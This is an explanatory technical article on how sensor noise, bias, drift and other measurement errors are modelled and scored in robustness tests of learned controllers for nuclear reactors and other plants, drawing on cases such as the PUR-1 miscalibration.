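# Sensor Noise and Measurement Uncertainty in Robustness Tests of Learned Controllers for Power Plants

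## What does a noise test of a learned plant controller examine?

In a noise test, engineers corrupt the sensor readings that an automatic controller receives, run it on its usual task, and compare the outcome with a run on clean readings. A learned controller, also called a policy, is a control rule produced by training, usually in the form of a neural network. Engineers set up the task and the training but do not write the rule. Noise matters because the measured value, which the sensor reports, nearly always differs a little from the true value, which is the actual state of the plant. The test measures how much further this difference makes the plant stray from its target, how much more the machinery moves, and how much closer the plant comes to a limit it must not cross.

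Researchers are developing learned controllers for nuclear reactors, among other plants, and have tried several on simulated reactors. Part of the interest comes from microreactors, which are small enough to transport and may have to run with few staff. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) link the economics of microreactors to autonomous control that keeps operating costs down.

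### The control loop

On a small grid with solar panels, demand on a reactor drops at midday and climbs in the evening. The reactor has to adjust its power to match, which engineers call load-following. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* simulates the Holos-Quad, a microreactor design with eight control drums around its core. Boron carbide, which absorbs neutrons, covers one side of each drum. Turning that side toward the core lowers the power, and turning it away raises the power.

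In a nuclear reactor's control loop, the reactor is the plant, and the sensors are neutron detectors that measure its power. The controller compares the measured power with the demanded power and calculates how far the control drums should turn. Motors, the actuators, turn the drums, which changes the power, and the detectors measure it again. At PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, this cycle takes less than a second (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*). Chatzidakis (2023) lists PUR-1's instruments: four neutron detectors, three area radiation monitors, an air monitor, and sensors for the water and the building pressure.

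Measurement error is harder to handle in a control loop than in a monitoring program, where a bad reading ends as a wrong number on a screen. In a control loop, the controller responds to the bad reading by moving the drums, which changes the reactor and therefore the next reading. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) makes the related point that a model that controls a reactor should be judged by the physical consequences of its actions over time, however plausible its estimates look.

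A separate protection system, outside this loop, monitors a few measured quantities and shuts the reactor down (a trip, or scram) when one of them reaches a fixed value, the trip setpoint. Curtiss-Wright, which made the digital control system for PUR-1, says the reactor trips automatically if certain parameters go beyond their set values. Because the protection system is separate, engineers can try an unproven controller without relying on that controller for safety. But a controller that lets the power wander may still cause needless trips, and the protection system also acts on measured values.

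### From readings to actions

The standard industrial controller is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. At each moment it computes the error e, the target minus the measured value, and demands an actuator movement

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt.

Suppose the grid requires 80% power and the detectors read 83%. The error is −3 percentage points. The first term turns the drums inward in proportion to that error. The second responds to the accumulated error, so it corrects even a small offset that persists for minutes. The third responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd. Because the rule has so few numbers, the engineer can work out on paper how a given fluctuation in the reading will move the drums, at least near a steady operating point.

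A learned controller replaces that formula with a network that may contain thousands of adjustable numbers. It can take in several signals at once, such as power, demand, drum angles and recent history, and its response need not be proportional to its inputs. This flexibility makes learned controllers attractive, but it also means that usually nobody can tell from the network itself how it will respond to a reading that is 1% too high, so testers feed it such readings and record the result.

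Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such a controller, works by trial and error in a simulator. At each step, the simulator gives the network the state, a set of numbers describing the reactor at that instant, and the network returns an action, such as a drum rotation. The simulator then computes the reactor's response and a reward, a score that is high when power is close to demand and lower otherwise, often with a deduction for excessive drum movement. A complete run, such as a day of changing demand, is called an episode.

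Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The Michigan team tried this with one network controlling all eight drums and with eight networks, one per drum, that shared information about the core. The second arrangement trained at least twice as fast, with a slightly higher error. In both arrangements, the learned control rule depends on the signals present in training. If the simulator always supplied exact values, training never penalised the controller for overreacting to fluctuating readings.

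### Measurement error, disturbances, wrong models and attacks

A controller can do badly for reasons that look alike on a chart of reactor power, and a noise test isolates one of them. Theos and colleagues use a standard pair of equations that keeps the main two apart:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k)

Here x is the true state of the reactor at step k, which consists of its neutron density and the concentrations of the fission products that release more neutrons after a delay. A describes how that state evolves, and y is the sensor readings. A noise test increases the measurement noise v, which changes only the readings, and does not alter the process noise w, which changes the reactor itself.

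An event at the University of New Mexico's research reactor illustrates a disturbance, the kind of change that belongs in w. In November 2022, the reactor was steady at 4 watts when staff removed a sample of iodised table salt that had been absorbing neutrons, according to an information notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2023). Power rose to 6 watts, the trip setpoint, and the reactor shut itself down. This could happen with every sensor reading correctly. A good controller should react quickly to such a change and ignore detector noise of the same size, but the first few readings may look identical in both cases, which causes much of the difficulty of control under noise.

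A wrong plant model is an error in A or in how the simulator models the actuators. At PUR-1, for example, Theos and colleagues moved an auxiliary rod in small steps and inferred from the neutron counts how strongly each position affects the reactor. Beyond 30 cm of travel, each step changed the count so little that detector uncertainty made up a large share of the apparent effect. A simulator built on these measurements would include that uncertainty as a modelling error. The real rod would then behave slightly differently from the one the controller was trained on, even if the reactor's sensors were perfect.

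Slides by Chatzidakis (2026) on a PUR-1 project show increased sensor noise and a low-level bias injection, in which an attacker adds a small constant offset to the signal, as separate cases. They are separated because an attacker, unlike a noisy detector, can choose the error that would do the most damage. Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence that a controller is secure.

A noise test examines measurement error, which is the measured value minus the true value, whatever its cause. This includes errors from late readings as well as random fluctuation. If power is climbing by half a percentage point per second and the reading arrives 0.4 seconds late, it is about 0.2 points too low. Errors in real instruments vary widely in size, and the largest need not be random, as was the case at PUR-1.

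Purdue replaced its reactor's neutron instruments in 2019 and miscalibrated them. NRC's *Purdue University Reactor* (2021), a notice of violation, states that the new instruments showed about one third of the actual power. Whenever the display went above 4 kilowatts, the reactor was above its licensed maximum of 12 kilowatts, which happened several times between October 2019 and September 2020. A radiation monitor at the top of the pool tripped the reactor twice. Staff judged the first of those signals erroneous and carried on. They found the calibration mistake in October 2020, when the radioactivity of a gold foil they had irradiated for an experiment indicated a higher power than they had expected.

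The random part of the error may have been tiny. PUR-1's supervisor says in Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) that the digital system reads power to a fraction of a watt, while the old analog one was good to perhaps 5%. Fine resolution does not correct a wrong calibration factor. Any controller using those channels, PID or learned, could have held the indicated power on target while the true power was three times the target. A test that adds only random noise around zero would not reveal this calibration error.

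### What the test scores

Nominal performance is the controller's result on a task with no added measurement error. Degradation is the change in that result when measurement error is added. If J(σ) is the average tracking error when the added noise has standard deviation σ, the degradation is J(σ) − J(0). Subtracting J(0) separates the effect of noise from nominal performance, since a controller that is mediocre on clean signals and hardly worse on noisy ones can have the same J(σ) as one that is excellent on clean signals but much worse on noisy ones.

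Testers have to compute the tracking error from the true value, not the corrupted reading the controller receives, because the error should measure how far the reactor actually was from its target. They also have to use the true value for the safety margin, which is the distance between the plant's state and a limit it must not exceed. If the limit is PUR-1's licensed maximum of 12 kilowatts, the operators appeared to have a margin of 8 kilowatts when the indicated power was 4 kilowatts, but the real margin was zero.

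### Why clean simulations are not enough

A simulator stores the exact value of every variable in its reactor, and the programmer can pass any of them to the controller, including quantities that no instrument in a real core measures. Theos and colleagues note that PUR-1's sensors cannot directly measure how neutron flux, temperature and coolant flow vary across the reactor. The sensor data also contain outliers, gaps, calibration drift and network delays, and Theos and colleagues warn that machine-learning models usually handle such irregular data poorly.

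A good result on clean signals shows that training found a workable rule for a controller with perfect information, but it may overstate how well that rule would work with real sensors. In a noiseless simulator, a controller can react sharply to a 0.1% change without penalty because every such change is real. With a real detector, many such changes are noise, and the same reaction would run the drum motors unnecessarily. Experiments are needed to show how often trained networks behave this way. The Michigan team tested imperfect readings in simulation and reports lower error than PID, but says the method needs extensive validation in more realistic conditions before it is used.

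Unlike a real plant, a simulation provides the true value for scoring. On a real reactor, the tester needs an independent reference such as the gold foils. At PUR-1, the foil measurement itself was faulty because of an efficiency factor for the detector that counted the foils' radiation.

### Learned control in real reactors by late 2026

Researchers have worked on neural-network control of reactors since at least the 1990s, but much of the recent work still has not been tried in a plant. University of New Mexico (2026) reports on networks, trained by reinforcement learning, that control a digital twin (a running computer model) of a sodium-cooled microreactor. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID* (2025) is more cautious and only adds a learned signal to a PID controller. When that signal vanished or stuck at one value, the PID part kept the system stable. The paper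 describes use in existing nuclear plants as a hope. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) is a recent example of similar work in fusion, though a tokamak is an experimental machine for confining hot plasma, not a power station.

The nearest thing to a deployment in a fission reactor is a demonstration at PUR-1 in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), a 13 July release, reports that a team in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power in real time through a cloud data centre in Virginia, with nobody on site moving a control rod by hand. The task was to hold power steady and damp small fluctuations, which is easier than following a changing demand. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls the demonstration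 a first for the United States.

Idaho National Laboratory says the team first used a conventional digital control loop and then made it "further autonomous" with a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The laboratory does not state outright that this model selected each rod movement. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model as itself simulating the physics, which would be a different function from selecting rod movements.

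Purdue's newsroom article, dated three days before the Idaho release, does not mention the run. In their August paper, Theos and colleagues list reinforcement learning alongside PID and predictive control as ways to drive the auxiliary rod. This confirms that the platform can host a learned controller, but not which controller was in charge in July. The word "autonomous" does not settle the question either. In the semi-autonomous design that Chatzidakis presented in March, under a separately funded project, fixed rules limit the possible actions, a learned model forecasts the result of each, and a fuzzy-logic scoring system chooses among them. It is safe to say that a reinforcement learning model was part of a closed loop that moved a rod in a real reactor. A natural reading of the Idaho release is that the model chose the movements, but this is still an inference.

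The demonstration was designed to carry little risk. PUR-1 is a teaching and research reactor that produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use. The auxiliary rod that Theos and colleagues describe makes only small changes to the reactor, and the digital twin sends commands to a testbed isolated from the reactor's own control system. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the reactor's safety controls could always override its commands. The loop used readings from a real reactor, including whatever errors they contained. But the laboratory's release gives no figures for the sensor noise, for the fluctuations before and after, or for how the learned version compared with the plain control loop, so the demonstration cannot substitute for a noise test.

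## What errors do power-plant sensors make?

Sensor errors differ in size and, more importantly for a controller, in how they change over time. A months-long offset and a millisecond flicker can be listed as the same percentage on a data sheet. Most steam-raising plants measure temperature, pressure, flow, and the water level in the vessel where steam forms (a steam generator in many reactors, a drum in a conventional boiler). Those that are nuclear also measure neutron power.

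### The main sensors and their faults

Neutron detectors respond quickly, producing pulses or a small current in proportion to the neutrons that reach them. Chen and Ray (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of a Boiling Water Reactor*, model the detector and its circuit as a first-order lag with an assumed time constant of 0.1 seconds. After a sudden change in power, the reading therefore covers about 63% of the distance to the new value in 0.1 seconds. For a pressurised-water reactor, Vajpayee, Becerra and colleagues (2021), in *LQGI/LTR based Robust Control Technique for a Pressurized Water Nuclear Power Plant*, add a logarithmic amplifier. Its output follows the logarithm of the power, so a fixed error in the output is the same percentage of the power at every power level.

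A neutron detector does not measure heat, so staff calibrate it against the thermal power, which they calculate from the coolant's flow and temperature rise. Faulty calibration caused the threefold error at PUR-1, and a smaller version of the problem appeared at the 6-megawatt research reactor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Quantifying measurement uncertainties of MIT Research Reactor's new digital nuclear safety system*, Parus (2018) compared four new digital channels with the thermal power during steady operation. Each channel's readings were normally distributed, and three standard deviations came to less than 1.6% of the average power, so one standard deviation was no more than about 0.5%. But each channel differed from the thermal power by an average of 4%, more than seven times the standard deviation. Averaging the four channels would halve any independent noise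 but would not reduce an offset they shared.

Plants measure temperature with resistance thermometers, in which a metal element's electrical resistance rises with temperature, or thermocouples, in which a junction of two metals produces a small voltage. Heat has to pass through a protective sheath to reach the sensor, so the response usually takes seconds. If the temperature climbs steadily at 0.5 °C per second, a sensor with a time constant of 4 seconds reads 2 °C too low. Poor contact between the thermometer and its sleeve is a characteristic fault that slows the response further but does not show in a steady reading.

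Small temperature errors matter most when engineers need the difference between two readings. Suppose coolant warms by 10 °C across a core and each thermometer has an independent error of 0.1 °C. The difference then has an error of about 0.14 °C, which causes a 1.4% error in the power calculated from it. Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) research reactor reduce such errors by matching each transmitter to the resistance curve of its thermometer, according to *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017).

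A pressure transmitter contains a diaphragm that bends under pressure, and its electronics turn the bending into a current. Manufacturers usually state its error as a percentage of span, the range between its lowest and highest readings. Transmitters commonly respond within a fraction of a second, but they often sit at the end of a narrow fluid-filled tube, the sensing line, which adds its own delay. In the usual test, technicians raise the pressure steadily and measure how far the output lags, according to *Noise Analysis* (2022) by AMS, a Tennessee company that sells such tests. Technicians prefer this ramp to a sudden step because most accident analyses for nuclear plants assume that pressure changes as a ramp.

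Corrosion deposits and solidified boron can block sensing lines, according to *Maintenance of Process Instrumentation in Nuclear Power Plants*. A partly blocked line may still give the correct pressure when it is steady but respond late to every change. Transmitters also age, and one 30-month research project investigated the loss of their internal oil, according to Blackwell's synopsis of the project's report. Drift is usually small, but it is not always harmless. In a question included in AMS's *Online Monitoring Technology to Extend Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2021), the NRC points to a few cases of "non-conservative" drift, which makes a plant look safer than it is.

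Flow often comes from a pressure measurement too. A venturi, a narrowed section of pipe, speeds up the water and lowers its pressure, and the flow is proportional to the square root of the pressure difference. The error in the flow reading therefore depends on the flow. If the pressure difference is wrong by 0.5% of span, the flow reading at full flow is wrong by 0.25%. At 30% flow, the same pressure error produces an error of about 0.8% of full flow, which is nearly 3% of the actual flow. A tester who uses one noise level for the whole operating range misses this. Argonne National Laboratory's *The STAT7 Code for Statistical Propagation of Uncertainties In Steady-State Thermal Hydraulics* (2020), which documents safety software for the MIT reactor, lists an uncertainty of 5% for pump flow at three standard deviations, or about 1.7% at one. The characteristic fault of a venturi is a buildup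 of deposits, which narrows the throat and makes the reading too high.

Level is also commonly measured using pressure. The transmitter measures the difference between the pressure at the bottom of the vessel and the pressure near the top, which gives the weight of water between them. Converting that weight into a height requires the water's density. In the simplest arrangement, if the water is 5% less dense than the value used in calibration, the level reading is about 5% too low. This bias changes with the plant's temperature, and therefore with operating conditions. The response time is roughly that of the transmitter and its lines, which can become blocked as in other pressure measurements.

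### Instrument noise and real fluctuations

Neutrons reach a detector at random moments, even at constant power. If a detector counts N pulses on average in each reading, the standard deviation of the count is √N and the relative noise is 1/√N, which is 1% for 10,000 counts and 10% for 100. A controller that reads the detector ten times a second therefore gets about three times as much relative counting noise as one that reads it once a second, so a noise level is hard to interpret without the sampling interval.

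Amplifiers and electrical interference add more noise. AMS's *Response Time Testing of Thermocouples and Pressure Transmitters* (2011) shows this noise as a fast ripple on top of slower fluctuations caused by turbulence, random heat transfer and vibration. The slower fluctuations are real changes in pressure at the end of the sensing line, so a perfect transmitter would show them.

Reactor power also fluctuates physically. Gurgen, Sahin and Whipple (2023), in *Quantifying Reactor Power Noise*, describe how steam bubbles in the coolant can raise the power, because less water absorbs neutrons, or lower it, because less water slows them down. Mechanical movement of parts inside the core is another source. They calculated a running signal-to-noise ratio from NIST reactor data, in normal operation and during fuel failures. An operator may therefore learn something about the core from a change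 in the noise.

A controller should ignore many of these real movements. Steam-generator level is the clearest case. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure falls and the bubbles in the boiling water expand, so the level rises for a while even though the vessel is losing water. The sensor reading is correct, but a controller that cuts the feedwater in response makes the shortage worse.

A controller should still respond to some real fluctuations. In the boiling-water reactor model that Chen and Ray use, which others had fitted to a stability test at the Vermont Yankee plant, a single coefficient links fuel temperature to the effect of steam bubbles on the reaction. Once this coefficient passes a critical value, the power settles into a repeating oscillation, and beyond about 1.65 times that value the behaviour may become chaotic. The controller needs to damp that oscillation, which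 differs from turbulence partly in whether the rods can move fast enough to help.

In the two equations for the control loop, real fluctuation belongs in the process noise w, and instrument noise belongs in the measurement noise v. A plant recording contains both. If a tester measures the standard deviation of the recording and puts all of it into v, the simulated sensors will be noisier than the real ones and the simulated reactor will fluctuate too little.

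Two sensors on the same quantity offer a way to separate them. Write the readings as

y₁ = s + v₁

y₂ = s + v₂

where s is the real fluctuation and v₁ and v₂ are independent instrument noise. The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is then the variance of s alone, and whatever variance is left in each channel is its own noise. Suppose both channels have a standard deviation of 0.5% and a correlation of 0.8. The real fluctuation has a standard deviation of about 0.45%, and the instrument noise about 0.22%. The method fails where the channels share a power supply or a source of interference, because it then counts shared electrical noise as movement of the plant.

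### Why plant noise is correlated

When a controller samples a plant signal quickly, the fluctuations are rarely independent from one sample to the next, as white noise would be. One reason is that a pocket of warmer water takes time to pass a thermometer, so a reading that is slightly high now will probably still be slightly high a tenth of a second later.

The sensor's own lag is another reason. Pass white noise through a first-order lag with time constant τ, sample the output every Δt seconds, and the correlation between neighbouring samples is

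exp(−Δt/τ).

For a neutron detector with τ = 0.1 seconds, the correlation between successive noise samples is 0.82 at fifty samples a second and practically zero at one sample a second. For a thermometer with τ = 4 seconds, it is still 0.78 at one sample a second. Noise that enters after the sensor's lag, such as interference in a cable, is not smoothed and can stay white.

Averaging removes less noise when successive errors are correlated. With independent errors, averaging 100 readings cuts the noise by a factor of ten. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.78, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional step between readings, the same reduction takes roughly eight times as many readings. A controller that smooths its inputs over recent history therefore benefits less from the smoothing.

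### Standard deviation and spectrum from a recording

To get a noise level from plant data, an engineer records the signal while the plant is steady, removes the mean and any slow trend, and computes

σ = √[ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1) ].

The standard deviation σ measures the size of the fluctuations but not their speed. To find how fast the signal fluctuates, engineers usually cut the record into segments, break each one into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform, and average the squared amplitudes across segments. The result, the power spectral density, shows how much of the variance lies at each frequency, and the area under the curve is σ². White noise gives a flat line, while a peak means that something is oscillating. At the Pakistan Research Reactor, Ansari and Ayazuddin (1984) measured the size and spectrum of neutron fluctuations to see how they depended on reactor power,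 coolant flow and control-rod position.

The spectrum of a first-order sensor's output is flat at low frequencies and falls off above a break frequency of 1/(2πτ), which is about 1.6 cycles per second for τ = 0.1 seconds. Engineers can therefore work out τ from the spectrum of a signal recorded in normal operation, without removing the transmitter. If a sensing line clogs, the break moves to a lower frequency. AMS, which does this testing commercially, reports that the noise method normally agrees with ramp and step tests, provided that the assumptions about the transmitter model and the input signal hold. Containment pressure fluctuates too little to excite the sensor, and Power Magazine describes a separate test for such cases. It also shows readings from a pressurised-water reactor in which one transmitter's fluctuations had a lopsided distribution, a sign of a problem in the transmitter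 or its line.

Sensor readings have to be recorded often enough to capture the error patterns being studied. Parus used data at one-minute intervals, which cannot reveal any pattern faster than one cycle every two minutes. A σ from one-minute data is a useful check on the size of the error, but it doesn't show how the error behaves between two actions of a controller as fast as PUR-1's.

Detecting drift requires a longer record and a reference for comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists methods for checking calibration during operation, including following trends, averaging redundant signals and comparing them with baselines. None of these methods will detect an offset that all the redundant channels share, unless the baseline comes from an independent measurement.

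### Combining several errors

A measurement channel has several sources of error, and engineers need one figure for all of them. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined uncertainty is the root sum of squares. Take a pressure channel with 0.5% of span for the accuracy of the transmitter, 0.5% for drift between calibrations, 0.5% for changes in room temperature and 0.25% for the readout:

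√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.25²) = √0.8125 ≈ 0.90% of span.

Plain addition gives 1.75%. That would be right only if every error reached its limit at the same moment and in the same direction, which is unlikely for independent causes. On a channel with a span of 20 megapascals, plain addition gives 0.35 megapascals, and the other method gives 0.18.

This smaller total assumes that the errors are independent. If a warm room pushed both the drift and the temperature term in the same direction, those two would add directly, giving 1.0%, and the total would be about 1.15%. A known bias also adds directly. If the channel is known to read 0.3% high and nobody corrects it, the error ranges from about −0.6% to +1.2%. Engineers use the same arithmetic to choose trip setpoints.

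Uncertainties must have the same confidence level before they can be added. *Sample of Uncertainty Analysis*, a worked example for heat-transfer experiments, gives uncertainties at two standard deviations unless otherwise marked, while Argonne National Laboratory's table for the MIT reactor uses three. A 5% uncertainty from the Argonne table must therefore be converted to 3.3% before it is added to figures given at two standard deviations.

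### From a data sheet to a noise level

Suppose a data sheet gives an accuracy of ±2% of full scale. If this is a 95% range and the error is Gaussian, the standard deviation σ is 2/1.96, or about 1% of full scale. If the manufacturer meant three standard deviations, σ is 0.67%. If ±2% is a hard limit and every value inside it is equally likely, σ is 2/√3, or about 1.15%. An error of 2% of full scale is 10% of the reading when the reading is one fifth of full scale.

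A tester makes a larger mistake by then using the whole σ to draw a new random error at every step. Of the four terms in the pressure example, drift and room temperature change over hours or months, and much of the transmitter's own inaccuracy may be a fixed offset, so these errors hardly change during a simulated day.

If a sensor's error has a total σ of 1% and its fast noise has a σ of 0.3%, the remaining error has a σ of √(1² − 0.3²), or about 0.95%, and stays nearly constant through a run. A test that uses 1% white noise instead makes the reading jump about three times as much as it should. The average of 100 readings in that test is off by only about 0.1%, while the real sensor's average would typically be off by nearly 1%. The test is therefore likely to exaggerate the wear on the rod motors and miss most of the sustained error in power. A more realistic test would draw one offset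 per run and add the fast noise separately.

### The MIT reactor's 1–2% noise

A figure for the MIT reactor may come from the same confusion. Radaideh, Seurin and colleagues (2021), in *NEORL*, write that an earlier study reported about 1–2% noise in power signals from the reactor's sensors. They added Gaussian noise of that size to 350 of 1,000 samples from a model of the reactor, then trained a neural network on a mixture of clean and noisy samples to predict the power of 22 fuel elements from the heights of six control blades. They found that the noise had a negligible effect, but the network never acted on a noisy reading, so the result is not evidence of how noise affects a controller.

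The cited study is Dave, Sun and colleagues (2020), *Thermal-hydraulic analyses of MIT reactor LEU transition cycles*. Its abstract describes a calculation of safety margins during the reactor's planned change to low-enriched uranium fuel, and mentions no measurement of signal noise. The calculation used the program STAT7, and three people worked on both the paper and Argonne National Laboratory's manual for the program. The manual lists a reactor-power uncertainty of 5% at three standard deviations, or 1.7% at one. This is within the 1–2% range, so the "noise" may well have begun as an uncertainty that analysts assumed for a safety calculation. This is an inference from matching numbers, and the paper may contain a separate noise figure.

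STAT7 treats the 5% as one would treat an unknown offset, rather than as noise that varies over time. For each of its many random trials, it draws one value for the reactor power and keeps it fixed while calculating a steady state. Parus's measurements at the same reactor are a better basis for a test. They show random variation of at most about 0.5% in the one-minute data and a separate offset of about 4%. White noise of 1–2% would overstate the random variation and omit the offset.

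## How are measurement errors put into a test?

In a simulated noise test, the simulator computes the true value of each sensor signal, and the test program adds an error to produce the measured value. The program has to keep the two values separate throughout the run.

### The test loop

A single run repeats five steps until the episode ends:

1. The simulator advances the true state of the plant by one step.
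2. The test program computes each measured value from the true value and an error formula.
3. The program passes the measured values, and nothing else, to the controller.
4. The controller returns an action, which the simulated actuators apply during the next step.
5. The program records the true tracking error and the actuator movement for the score.

The tester repeats the run at several noise levels, including zero to measure nominal performance. Each level needs several random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator), because a single run may draw unusually mild or harsh noise.

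Mistakes are easiest to make in step 3, because the true values are in the same program. Suppose the controller takes in both the power and its rate of change. If the program computes the rate from the true power, the controller gets a noise-free signal that no real plant could supply. A similar mistake can occur when the controller takes in its last ten readings, which the program has to store as the controller first received them. If the program draws new noise for the old readings at every step, the controller can average the repeated draws and estimate the true value more accurately than it could in a plant.

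Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, built this separation into a simulation of building ventilation. The controller increases the airflow when the measured carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million (ppm). A reference controller follows the same rule with the same delay but receives the true concentration, so any difference between the two comes from the sensors. The two controllers' actions differed in 2.59% of steps with ordinary sensor errors and in 7.00% with eight times the drift. Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed in either case. The building is synthetic and its controller only switches between two airflows, so the small effect is weak evidence about a reactor. But the experiment shows why a tester should score the plant's true state as well as count wrong actions.

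### Formulas for the errors

In the table, x[k] is the true value of one signal at step k, y[k] is the measured value, and z[k] is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Error | Formula | Real error it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian noise | y[k] = x[k] + σ·z[k] | Amplifier noise, electrical interference |
| Proportional noise | y[k] = x[k]·(1 + r·z[k]) | Noise at the output of a logarithmic amplifier |
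| Correlated noise | y[k] = x[k] + n[k], with n[k+1] = φ·n[k] + e[k] | Noise that a sensor's lag or a filter has smoothed |
| Bias | y[k] = x[k] + b | A wrong calibration factor near one operating point, a wrong water density in a level reading |
| Drift | y[k] = x[k] + d·(k − k₀) from step k₀ | An ageing transmitter, deposits building up in a venturi |
| Stuck signal | y[k] = s from step k₀ | A frozen transmitter or data link |
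| Quantisation | y[k] = q·round(x[k]/q) | The finite steps of a digital converter |

Most published tests start with additive Gaussian noise, as Tunkle and colleagues did for the power signal of their microreactor. Real failures in nuclear environments rarely look like this, according to *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024), a study of networks that infer quantities no sensor can reach. It lists drift, correlated noise and dropouts as more typical. The study's drift test adds one constant to every input, which the table defines as a bias, so readers need to check the formula behind a label.

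Additive and proportional noise differ most at low power. Suppose a detector's noise is 1% of full power when the reactor runs at full power. At a quarter of full power, additive noise is still 1% of full power, while proportional noise falls to 0.25%. Counting noise grows with the square root of the power, so it falls to 0.5%, which neither formula gives.

For correlated noise, φ sets how long an error persists, and e[k] is a fresh draw of white noise (not the control error in the PID formula). To give n[k] a standard deviation of σ, the tester must give e[k] a standard deviation of

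σ·√(1 − φ²).

For a neutron detector with a lag of 0.1 seconds, sampled fifty times a second, φ is 0.82 and e[k] needs a standard deviation of 0.57σ. Using σ instead makes the noise 1.75 times too large. The first noise value, n[0], should have standard deviation σ, because starting it at zero gives the first readings too little noise.

A test that includes drift or a stuck signal must set when the fault starts. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on faults in smart-home sensors, defines both faults with a start and a duration, and allows a stuck value inside or outside the normal range. A power reading that freezes at 80% does no harm while the true power and the demand both stay at 80%. If demand then rises to 85%, the reading stays 5 percentage points below it, and a PID controller's integral term keeps raising the power.

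*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) scales each fault by a severity from 0 to 1 and spreads the drift over the whole input window, so the drift rate depends on the window's length. In a plant test, a one-day episode can treat ordinary drift as a constant bias, because a transmitter that drifts by 0.5% of span in 18 months moves about 0.001% in a day. A drift of several per cent within the episode represents a failing sensor.

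Quantisation is usually the smallest of these errors. A 10-bit converter divides the span into 1,024 steps of about 0.1%. For a step size q, the rounding error has a standard deviation of q/√12, or 0.03% of span. The program should add electrical noise before rounding, to match the order in the hardware. Without noise, the reading stays constant and then jumps by a whole step, and a controller that responds to the rate of change may treat the jump as a sudden movement.

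One experiment suggests that the choice of error formula can matter more than the choice of controller. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) tested four learned controllers that balance a pole on a simulated cart, with 25 runs at each noise level. All four coped with white noise on their readings. A constant offset that began two steps into the run did much more damage at lower magnitudes, while an offset lasting only two steps had no effect even when it was very large. A cart and pole is very different from a power plant, but the experiment is a reason to be suspicious of robustness claims based on white noise alone.

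### Noise proportional to the state in CAPE

*CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026) applies proportional noise in a benchmark for simulated 1:43-scale racing cars. It compares five conventional controllers: PID, another feedback law, and three predictive controllers, which use a model to plan several steps ahead. Only the models of the car are learned. The noise affects six signals: the car's two position coordinates, heading, two velocities and rate of turn. The standard deviation of the noise is a percentage of each signal's current magnitude, and the benchmark raises that percentage from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5.

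Noise proportional to the reading makes sense for a speed sensor, whose error may well grow with speed, but less sense for position. With 3% noise, a car 1 metre from the map's origin along one axis has a position error of about 3 cm on that axis, while one near zero has almost none. Moving the origin would change the test without changing the car or its sensors. Temperature has the same problem, since a 1% error at 300 °C is 3 °C if the reading is in Celsius but 5.7 °C if it is in kelvin.

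CAPE also changes several things at once. Going from 0% to 1% measurement noise adds a 2% random disturbance to the car's motion, a 20-millisecond steering delay, a wandering bias in the motion sensor and a crosswind. It also makes the car 5% heavier, changes the tyre stiffness and cuts the available grip by 10%. Above 1%, the measurement noise and the motion disturbance rise together. The benchmark shows how a car and controller cope as conditions worsen overall, but testers can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from sensor noise. To isolate that effect, a tester would raise the noise with everything else fixed and add the other problems in separate runs.

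### Why the score must use the true value

Suppose a controller holds the true power exactly on target. The measured tracking error at each step is then just the noise with its sign reversed. For Gaussian noise, the average of its absolute value is

σ·√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

A tester who scores the measured value would therefore record an average error of 0.80σ even when the reactor tracks perfectly, all of it from sensor noise. If σ is 2% of full power, the average error is 1.6% per step. Over 200 one-second steps, this adds up to about 319 %-seconds (percentage points of power multiplied by seconds), give or take about 17 depending on the white-noise sequence.

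This floor also hides differences between controllers. Let the true tracking error be Gaussian with standard deviation s, and let the noise be white, so that it is independent of the present state of the plant. The average measured error is then

0.80·√(s² + σ²).

With σ = 2%, a controller with s = 0.5% scores 1.65%, and one with s = 1% scores 1.78%. The second controller's true error is twice as large, but its score is only 8% worse. Subtracting the nominal result does not help, because the noiseless run has no floor, so the whole floor would be counted as degradation.

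Bias distorts the score in the opposite direction. A controller can hold the reading on target while the true power is wrong, as with the miscalibrated instruments at PUR-1, and a score based on the measured value then shows no error. The same score would favour a controller that follows slowly varying noise, because this brings the reading closer to the target while moving the true power away from it.

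*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) applies the same principle to forecasting. It corrupts the inputs to a forecasting model and compares the model's forecasts with the true future state. It does not cover closed-loop effects, in which a bad reading affects the plant through the controller.

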